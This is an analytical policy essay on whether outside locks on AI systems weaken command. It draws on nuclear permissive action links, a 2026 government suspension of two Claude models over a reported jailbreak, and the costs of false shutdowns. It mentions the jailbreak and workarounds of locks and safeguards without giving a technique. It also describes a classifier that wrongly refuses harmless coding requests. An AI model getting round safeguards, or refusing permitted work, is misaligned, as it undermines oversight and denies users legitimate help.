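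## Does an outside lock weaken command? The record of nuclear weapon locks

Hegseth's complaint about a supplier's veto resembles one that American generals made in the 1960s about permissive action links (PALs), the nuclear weapon locks that open only with a code from a higher authority. American forces have used these locks for more than sixty years, so their record is the best available test of whether a lock that someone else controls weakens command.

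### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use, because an enemy who doubted that they would might be tempted to strike first. They must never go off by accident or without authority, because a single explosion could start a war that threatened civilisation. Feaver explained in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his 2017 testimony to a Senate committee, that a measure that helps with one requirement can compromise the other. If junior officers have the means and the authority to fire, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing its leaders, but an officer "confused in the fog of battle" might fire by mistake. Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear command, thinks politicians asked the military "to do the impossible", according to *Sagan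 on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

A coded lock serves the "never" requirement, that nuclear weapons never be used without authorization. But the lock fails closed, so if the mechanism jams or the code does not arrive, it works against the "always" requirement, that the weapons always work when their use is ordered. Feaver says such a system would "fail impotent" rather than merely fail safe.

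A lock weakens command less than it first appears to if officers receive the code with every valid order, because a working lock then stops only people who have no order. The difficult case is an officer whose headquarters no longer exists. The President may have authorised that officer in advance to fire, but the officer cannot do so without the code.

Giving the codes to more people would help, but it could also weaken control. Steven Bellovin, a Columbia University computer scientist who has collected public information about PALs, quotes Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon nuclear official, on this tradeoff. Cotter wrote that giving the codes to too many people could compromise control, while keeping them in too few places could leave the force unable to respond after an attack. The Pentagon gave high priority to surviving an attack, and the codes went to a fairly large number of people,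 though not to the commanders of individual weapons.

Another partial remedy is to unlock a weapon before ordering its use. Feaver's book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) distinguishes the message that unlocks a weapon from the message that authorises an attack. B-1 bomber crews on nuclear alert took off with the PALs in their bombs already unlocked, but a separate switch kept them from releasing the bombs until they received another code.

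### From combination locks to twelve digits

The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. A later version had four digits, so that two people could each know half the combination. Petrie's suggestion of multiple signatures for chip licences is similar but more complex. Electromechanical switches followed, some of which aircrews could operate from the cockpit. The next locks took six-digit codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If such a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of finding the code.

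Later designs accepted several codes. A headquarters could unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked, use a training code that let crews practise without unlocking anything, or disable a weapon altogether. The most recent lock in Bellovin's Columbia University study takes a twelve-digit code.

A longer code does not help if someone can bypass the lock, and designers realised that this would be fairly easy with the first models. So they buried the lock deep inside the weapon and made tampering disable the weapon until a factory rebuilt it. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987), quoted by Bellovin, gives an expert view that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. In 1976 an admiral had been more cautious, telling Congress that PALs were there to "reduce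 the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

### Kennedy's order

The United States first wanted these locks for weapons it had stationed in allied countries. Shortly before John F. Kennedy became president, a congressional inspection team found fully operational American nuclear weapons on aircraft in Germany and Turkey, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At the German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the team asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

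Kennedy wondered whether these arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He sent no more weapons to the NATO allies until plans for PALs were under way.

The decision came on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) reproduces the memorandum with a report by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the last: stop a single psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat, and make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought existing measures partly met the first aim. The last would require weapons that destroyed themselves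 if someone tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner also offered five programmes of different sizes. The smallest, at about $3 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, which covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, including those held by American forces. It was due for completion in August 1964.

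The armed services objected that they would lose some of their independence and that a malfunction might leave them without weapons in a crisis. Wiesner answered the second objection quite convincingly. The equipment was simple, and he reported general agreement that it would not make the weapons less reliable. The code could be sent wherever an order to fire could be sent. If necessary, the President could release the codes to American custodians in the field, who would then be as ready to fire as they had been without locks.

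That last offer did little for the services' independence, because the President would decide when to make it. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin thinks they misread it, because the order arose from fears about host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning the bases. He is right about the main motive, but Wiesner's third aim mentioned "our own" forces, so the generals' suspicion had some basis.

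The Cuban missile crisis began four months later, before the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had their locks. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission. Without locks, Kennedy's only sure way to prevent an unauthorized launch was to have the missiles destroyed, which would also have made an authorized launch impossible.

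### Thirty-five years to reach every service

In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Progress was still slow, and different weapons came under code control for different reasons.

| Weapons | When crews came to need a code from outside | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
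| Shorter-range weapons with NATO | From the early 1960s, with gaps until about 1976 | Fear of seizure by an ally or capture by an enemy |
| Minuteman missiles in the United States | 1977 | A plan to let crew members sleep on duty |
| Submarine missiles | By 1997 | A safety review in 1991 |

The gaps in the first row came to light in 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. US Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of them. Fitting PALs to the rest took another two years. In 1981 about half the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap for some weapons.

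The Navy had better reasons than the other services for resisting locks. Enemies were unlikely to capture a weapon at sea, no foreign crews had custody of one, and submarines are hard to reach by radio. The slowest radio system that Bellovin describes carries about one bit a minute, so a twelve-digit code would take some 40 minutes to arrive. Faster systems existed, but they might not be reliable after an attack. The Navy relied instead on keys and on procedures that involved most of the crew. A commission under the first President Bush recommended code control for submarines as well, and the Navy had installed it by 1997, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), citing a BBC programme.

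### Eight zeros

The Minuteman is a long-range missile that crews launch from underground control centres. In August 1963 the Department of Defense was still putting off deciding whether to lock it (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Robert McNamara, then Defense Secretary, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got locks.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set every lock to 00000000. He added that the launch checklist required crews to check that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. When Blair told McNamara this in 2004, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

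Congress eventually asked the Air Force about this. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command.

The denial may mean only that no crew ever used that code to enable a missile for war, which would be true of any code, because no crew was ever ordered to fire in war. Or it may mean that the zeros were a resting position and that crews would have entered a real code before a launch. The Air Force manual of June 1973 is consistent with the second reading, since it says the switches would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions".

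Blair (2015) replied by citing the rest of the manual. The 1973 launch checklist had no step for entering a code, and the crew just turned a switch. A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the March 1978 version, after new panels had replaced the old ones. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes "removing the launch enable code" from the control centres and sending it with the launch order instead.

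That history is the best evidence in the dispute because it is the Air Force's own account and was written decades before the dispute began. If the command had to remove the code from the control centres in 1977, the crews must have had it until then. The history does not give the digits, but Blair's account of them fits the manual and his own experience. He is probably right about the zeros and almost certainly right that crews could unlock their missiles without anyone else's permission.

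His claim does not mean that one officer could have started a war by dialling eight zeros. Launching a missile also required two people to turn keys, and HuffPost points to further safeguards, such as locked safes and verified orders. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force told Congress that two separate control centres must command a launch, using codes that neither stores. But the Air Force was describing current procedure, so its statement does not show what crews could do before 1977.

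The claim also does not show that the locks in Europe had trivial codes. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that the Minuteman panel controlled the missile and was not part of the warhead. A PAL in the strict sense sits inside the weapon, so it can still protect a warhead that a thief has removed from its missile.

The zeros illustrate what Feaver calls the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds that their seniors may not know about. The two launch keys were several metres apart so that nobody could turn both alone, but Bellovin has read that launch officers kept discovering they could do it with a spoon and string. McNamara may have been worse off with a fictitious lock than with none, because he believed the risk was under control.

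### British officers and their keys

Britain considered coded locks but rejected them. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, told the Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, that the country needed PALs to keep its weapons under "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy answered that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances. Jones reported in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, for the BBC's *Newsnight*, that the Royal Air Force armed its bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until it withdrew them in 1998.

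But the key was only part of the system. BASIC's *A History of the UK WE 177* (2019), a study of the British bomb, describes how the Navy kept its arming keys and the tables for checking orders in a safe inside another safe, under a rule that required two people to be present. British ministers' control therefore depended on officers following procedure.

Britain's missile submarines still have no PALs, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident*. Trust in officers is one explanation, but the submarines must also be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests a commander would use to decide whether this had happened is whether the *Today* programme on BBC radio had been silent for several days. A lock that needed a code from London would make retaliation impossible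 in the situation the submarines are meant for.

No British officer is known to have armed a nuclear weapon without orders, but neither is any American officer, even in the years before the American locks. The British record therefore supports the Royal Navy's view less than it seems to. Feaver counts "far too many close calls", but none ended in an unauthorised explosion, so the outcomes don't show which country made the better choice.

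### When the lock-holder is a foreign government

The American generals needed codes from a president they already answered to. Other operators have had to consider a lock controlled by another country, a situation closer to that of a hospital or an army that depends on a foreign AI company.

The NATO allies could have the weapons only with an American lock. The Italian government wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, but a PAL gave it none, since the Americans held the codes. The allies could hardly object because the weapons were American property.

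Pakistan built its own nuclear weapons, so it could refuse American locks. After 2001, American officials considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials feared that the devices might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their arsenal. The *New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the United States had spent about $100 million on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, and that Pakistan was believed to have developed its own coded locks.

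The Pakistani fear was reasonable, whatever the Americans intended. A good PAL resists attempts to inspect its workings, so the buyer of a foreign one cannot easily prove that it contains nothing besides the lock. Chinese regulators had a similar worry about Nvidia's H20 chip. France avoided the problem in the 1970s by designing its own locks. French scientists described their work to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track, so no American hardware had to go into a French weapon.

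When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, but Moscow kept the codes. The same locks that had kept Soviet officers under their own government's control now gave a foreign government control over weapons on Ukrainian soil. Some Ukrainian leaders had anticipated this problem. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* reports that they regarded Moscow's centralised control of the weapons as an obstacle to independence, and in July 1990 the Ukrainian parliament declared that the country would not acquire nuclear arms.

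Western analysts estimated that Ukraine could have broken the codes and taken full operational control within 12 to 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023). Harvard's Belfer Center likewise judges that Ukraine had the scientific capacity to develop what it lacked fairly quickly. Nobody tested these estimates, because Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and the last warheads had left by 1996. But a country with physical possession, skilled engineers and plenty of time is much harder to lock out than a thief, and even a good lock may only delay it.

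### Why the resistance ended

Kennedy's order was essential to overcoming the services' resistance, and he had some leverage because he was holding back weapons that NATO commanders wanted. Feaver also credits "far-seeing congressional advocates". But an order from the top was not enough, since Strategic Air Command appears to have defeated the purpose of the Minuteman locks for years while the Defense Secretary believed they were working.

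Better reliability does not explain the change either. By May 1962 Wiesner could report general agreement that the equipment would not make the weapons less dependable, yet Minuteman crews went without real codes for another 15 years. The commanders' deeper fear was that a code might not reach them in time, and a better lock could not remove that fear.

The services seem to have accepted the locks because they got something in return. A captured weapon with a PAL would be useless, so the Army could station nuclear weapons near the West German border, where the enemy might overrun them in the first days of a war. Spreading the weapons out also made them harder to destroy. According to Bellovin, the freedom to station weapons this way eventually persuaded the military.

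Something similar happened with Minuteman. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer launch officers, who would be on duty more often and need to sleep during their shifts. That meant relaxing the rule that two people must always watch each other, so the command needed a technical safeguard to replace it. In 2004 Blair suggested that the cause was instead his own warnings that terrorists might seize a control centre, and Bellovin also credits Blair's appeal to Congress. Both may have contributed, but the official history supports the explanation about sleep. The Navy had the least to gain from a lock and was the last to accept one.

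### How far the comparison with AI holds

Permissive action links (PALs) strengthened the President's command by making it harder for subordinates to use nuclear weapons on their own, so they are good evidence against the claim that any lock weakens an army. But the President both gave the order and controlled the lock, so an attack still needed only one decision. When a supplier or regulator holds the lock on an AI system, someone outside the chain of command can refuse an order from the operator's commander, so the operation needs two separate decisions.

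A PAL also restricts an act that nobody wants to perform and that has not happened in war since 1945. If the lock on a stored bomb jams in peacetime, technicians can repair it and nobody is worse off. An AI system, by contrast, is in use all day. Suppose the 7,000 clinicians with access to Stanford's chat tool each make ten requests a day, and a usage lock wrongly refuses one request in 10,000. That error rate would be excellent by most standards, but it would still produce seven false refusals every day.

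PALs are even weaker evidence about shutting down a system that is already running. An external shutdown control must be able to do this, whereas a PAL only controls whether use can begin. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) records the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, explaining that once the President has given a nuclear order and the military has verified it, "there is no way to revoke it".

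The comparison with nuclear locks works best for rare, serious actions within a single organisation. An army could let an AI system analyse intelligence without restriction but require a code from its own headquarters before the system could fire a weapon. The army would lose no authority to an outsider, and the lock would seldom interfere with routine work. A hospital could likewise require a senior doctor's code before its system could give an unusually dangerous dose of a drug. But these are internal controls, and few operators who object to outside control would object to them.

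The cases of Pakistan and Ukraine are better guides to external locks than the case of the American generals. They suggest that an operator with its own expertise will try to avoid a foreign lock, while an operator without that expertise may have to accept the lock or give up the system. Neither case shows that the lock would have failed in an emergency.

### Evidence that would settle the point

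The nuclear record does not show how often a lock would have kept a crew with a valid order from firing in time, which is the figure that matters most. Exercises must have produced some evidence, but the results are secret. Even complete records might not settle much. Showing with 95% confidence that a lock fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and few nuclear units can have rehearsed a full release that often under realistic conditions.

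AI operators could get much better evidence than the nuclear record provides. A hospital or an army could give the same tasks to two similar teams, one with an external lock on its AI system and one without, and cut the connection to the lock-holder partway through. It could then count the valid instructions that the lock delayed or refused and the unauthorised ones that it stopped. The operator would have to record refusals that come from the model's training separately, because they would continue if the lock were removed. It should also check for workarounds, such as shared passwords or an unlocked model that staff keep in reserve.

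If the team with the lock worked as well and as quickly as the other team, even with the connection down, it would be hard to argue that outside locks weaken command. If it fell behind, or quietly switched to the unlocked model, the operators would have a strong case. An AI system is in constant use, which makes a lock on it more of a burden than a PAL but also far easier to test. A busy hospital could complete 3,000 attempts in a morning.

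## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence? The June 2026 suspension

The June 2026 order against two Claude models was the first time any government had blocked access to a model already in service, according to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026). The government gave almost no reasons, the developer disagreed but complied, and 18 days later the government withdrew the order. The case is therefore a good test of who should be able to order a shutdown and how much they should have to prove first.

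### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had filters and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair software weaknesses. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters in the Miami Herald, 2026).

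Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Jassy had first mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

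Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told by phone at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not explain. Anthropic left them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline for every customer by about 10 p.m.

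The binding letter worked in under five hours, after an informal demand had failed. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic obeyed while publicly arguing that he was wrong. A government can evidently stop a hosted model quickly without persuading its developer, at least when the developer is a domestic company that intends to obey the law.

The order lasted much longer than the shutdown took.

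| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington reached an impasse, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter |
| 18 June | Four members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions |
| 23 June | Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations |
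| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide |

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order required a licence before any "foreign person" could use the models, in any country, and did not mention American users. The term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included many people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

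Suppose a hospital in Ohio had been using Fable 5 to summarise patients' records. Its program would send every request through the hospital's account, without showing whether the user was an American doctor or a Canadian nurse on a work visa. Anthropic would have to either risk prosecution for giving the nurse access or close the account and cut off the doctor too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that agents and internal tools, which pass requests on automatically, make it even harder to tell American users from foreign ones.

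An order limited to particular countries would have been easier to apply, but it might have changed little because Anthropic already blocked access from inside China.

If the source at Anthropic is right about the 1 p.m. call, officials had already asked the company to take both models down completely, so the worldwide shutdown was probably close to what they wanted and not an accident of drafting. Export law gave them no direct way to order the shutdown for Americans.

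### A letter without published reasons

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not make them public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letters appeal to officials because they impose a requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need.

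Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. He told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that this letter had no interagency review.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered all Britons and Canadians.

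Using a hosted model may not even be an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

The government could reply that access gives the technology away slowly, because a rival can train its own model on millions of answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a precedent against this argument. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not count it as an export to give the finished program to a foreigner in the United States. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might be controlled technology if they contained information necessary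 for cyberattacks. That theory could justify a ban on dangerous answers, but not on a summary of a patient's history.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Now that the letter's text is known, Bullock's view seems more accurate. No court has ruled on the question, because Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

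### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. He noted that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

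In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

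Amazon's involvement supports arguments on both sides. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger. But Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, and the government restricted only Anthropic's models.

An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This does not quite answer Anthropic, which was comparing what the bypass had produced, while the official was comparing what the whole model could do if its safeguards failed. A narrow bypass of a dangerous model is worth worrying about if someone can extend it to more of the model's abilities, but nobody has shown publicly that anyone could extend this one. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.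 On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case and the suspension looks like a false trigger, though secret evidence could change that.

The government's reasons were also unclear. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, while Sacks wrote about the jailbreak. A source told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. These concerns need different remedies, since a better filter on Fable 5 would do nothing about an intruder who already had access to Mythos.

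Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. If officials had finished that assessment before Amazon called, it is odd that they let the launch go ahead or waited to act afterwards. If they began it after the call, they had about a day to complete it.

### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

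The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, the department's own testers thought highly of protections that the department had judged inadequate.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Customers got Fable 5 back with a tighter usage lock, which wrongly refuses some requests from programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

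Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Little in these promises required the models to be off during the negotiations.

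The order seems to have influenced other companies. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models on 26 June to only a small group of partners first, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to officials before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the scheme, which makes it less voluntary. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

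### What customers lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably includes everyone who could have used the model, because it had been available for only three days. Gartner thought the short period limited the immediate damage. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June, but Copilot's other Claude models kept working. GitHub had been introducing Fable 5 gradually and had left it off by default for business customers.

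Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, claimed much greater harm. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), its lawsuit called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development". The interruption was no doubt real, but it is hard to believe that the company's survival depended on a tool it had used for three days when the previous model was still available. Legion dropped the case before a court could test the claim.

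The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because organisations were using it to defend themselves. The order was meant to protect against hackers, but it took a defensive tool away from some of their likely targets. About 200 companies belonged to Project Glasswing, and some American members kept an earlier preview version, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. On 26 June, after two weeks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June the company was still negotiating access for other members, including foreign ones. By then more than 130 security executives had called for an end to the order, according to Risky Bulletin's *China arrests members of Silver Fox cybercrime group*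 (2026).

Reliable figures for lost work or money are scarce. A model that hospitals had used for a year would have been much harder to replace than one they had barely tried. Gartner advises companies to decide in advance which tasks can move to another model and which would have to go back to people.

### Evidence, notice and review

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued much the same in an essay earlier that month, adding that the decision should draw on a third-party assessment.

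A rule on evidence would probably have made the most difference. It could have required officials to state in writing what a model let people do that they could not already do with other tools. By Anthropic's figures, Amazon's report would have failed that test, and the government would have needed either better evidence or a reason to restrict the other models as well. Four House members, including Ted Lieu, asked for this comparison in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

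Anthropic is drafting a scale for such judgements with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

The scale is sensible, but developers should not decide what score justifies a shutdown. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and any government would want to act before then.

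Better notice would have helped Anthropic argue its case more than fix the problem. A day or two would probably have been too short to train and test a new classifier, but Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models before the shutdown. When a threat is real, however, attackers can use the notice period too. A temporary order would avoid this because it could take effect at once, then lapse after, say, 72 hours unless officials showed their evidence to a judge. Under that rule, Lutnick's order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June, the same day Anthropic's engineers were at the Commerce Department discussing the problem. The actual order applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

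Review by other departments might have achieved little. The State Department could have spoken up for allies who were losing access, but Pete Hegseth, whose department would also have had a say, publicly celebrated the order. A court would have been more independent. But Legion sued 11 days after the shutdown, and the government withdrew the order a week later, before the court ruled.

It matters that a customer brought the case. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court, so it had strong reasons to negotiate with the administration instead of suing it again. A developer in that position may never challenge a bad order. Yet H.R. 9917 would allow only the developer to appeal, not a customer like Legion.

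### How to settle the dispute

Congress could settle the legal question for future cases by enacting the bill on remote access, preferably with a standard of proof. BIS could also publish a general control with technical thresholds, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that developers would know in advance which models it covered.

Settling the factual dispute would take an experiment. An independent laboratory could apply the technique in Amazon's report to Fable 5 as it stood on 12 June, and give the same tasks to the other models without their safeguards interfering. It should also spend some weeks trying to extend the bypass to more dangerous tasks. If Fable 5 then did things the others could not, the government was right to worry, even if it handled the matter badly. Otherwise, Lutnick suspended the models over abilities that anyone could already get elsewhere.

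Any evidence that someone used the jailbreak in an attack may be gone. According to GitHub, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, then deletes them. Unless someone saved them, the records from the model's first three days would have been deleted by 12 July, five days before S&P Global reported Kessler's testimony.

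## Will the lock fail when the system is needed?

American generals worried that a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, might fail in a crisis. Hospitals and armies have the same reason to worry about a lock on an AI system. Any lock will eventually trigger by mistake, so an operator needs to work out how many false triggers it can tolerate.

### How many false triggers are too many

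A lock is worth having if:

(yearly chance of a disaster) × (chance the lock stops it) × (harm) > (yearly number of false triggers) × (loss from each)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would do $10 billion of harm, and that the lock would stop it 80% of the time. The lock then prevents an average of $80 million of harm a year (1% × 80% × $10 billion).

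If a wrongful stop costs a hospital group $500 million, the lock is worth having if it triggers falsely less than 0.16 times a year, or about once every six years. If a wrongful stop costs an army the equivalent of $20 billion, the limit is 0.004 times a year, or once every 250 years. The hospitals should therefore accept a lock that triggers falsely once every 20 years, at an average cost of $25 million a year. The army should refuse the same lock because its average cost would be $1 billion a year.

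The 1% is the weakest figure, because nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to estimate it well. If the true chance is 10%, both limits are ten times higher. Two operators with the same costs could therefore disagree about a lock because one estimates a higher chance than the other.

The loss from a false trigger also depends on when it happens. Suppose the army is in serious combat 5% of the time, and a stop at any other time costs it almost nothing. If false triggers come at random, the average loss falls to $1 billion, and the army can accept one every 12 years or so. But an enemy who gained control of the switch would wait for a battle to use it. An operator therefore needs to know what causes false triggers as well as how often they happen.

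A lock can also be good for the country but bad for the hospitals, because much of the $80 million gain would come from protecting outsiders, while the hospitals and their patients would suffer from a wrongful stop. The supplier may bear none of that loss. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that Anthropic's standard terms exclude all liability for the consequences of a suspension.

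### Trains that would not start

False triggers have four main causes: a fault in the lock, a lost connection, an attacker who takes control of the switch, and a lock-holder acting in its own interest. A Polish dispute over locked trains is probably an example of the fourth, although the manufacturer denies it.

Lower Silesian Railways ran 11 Impuls trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag, and an independent workshop, SPS, maintained them. In 2022, several would not start after SPS serviced them. According to RAILTARGET, a trade publication, more than half the trains were out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced penalties of several thousand zlotys a day. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

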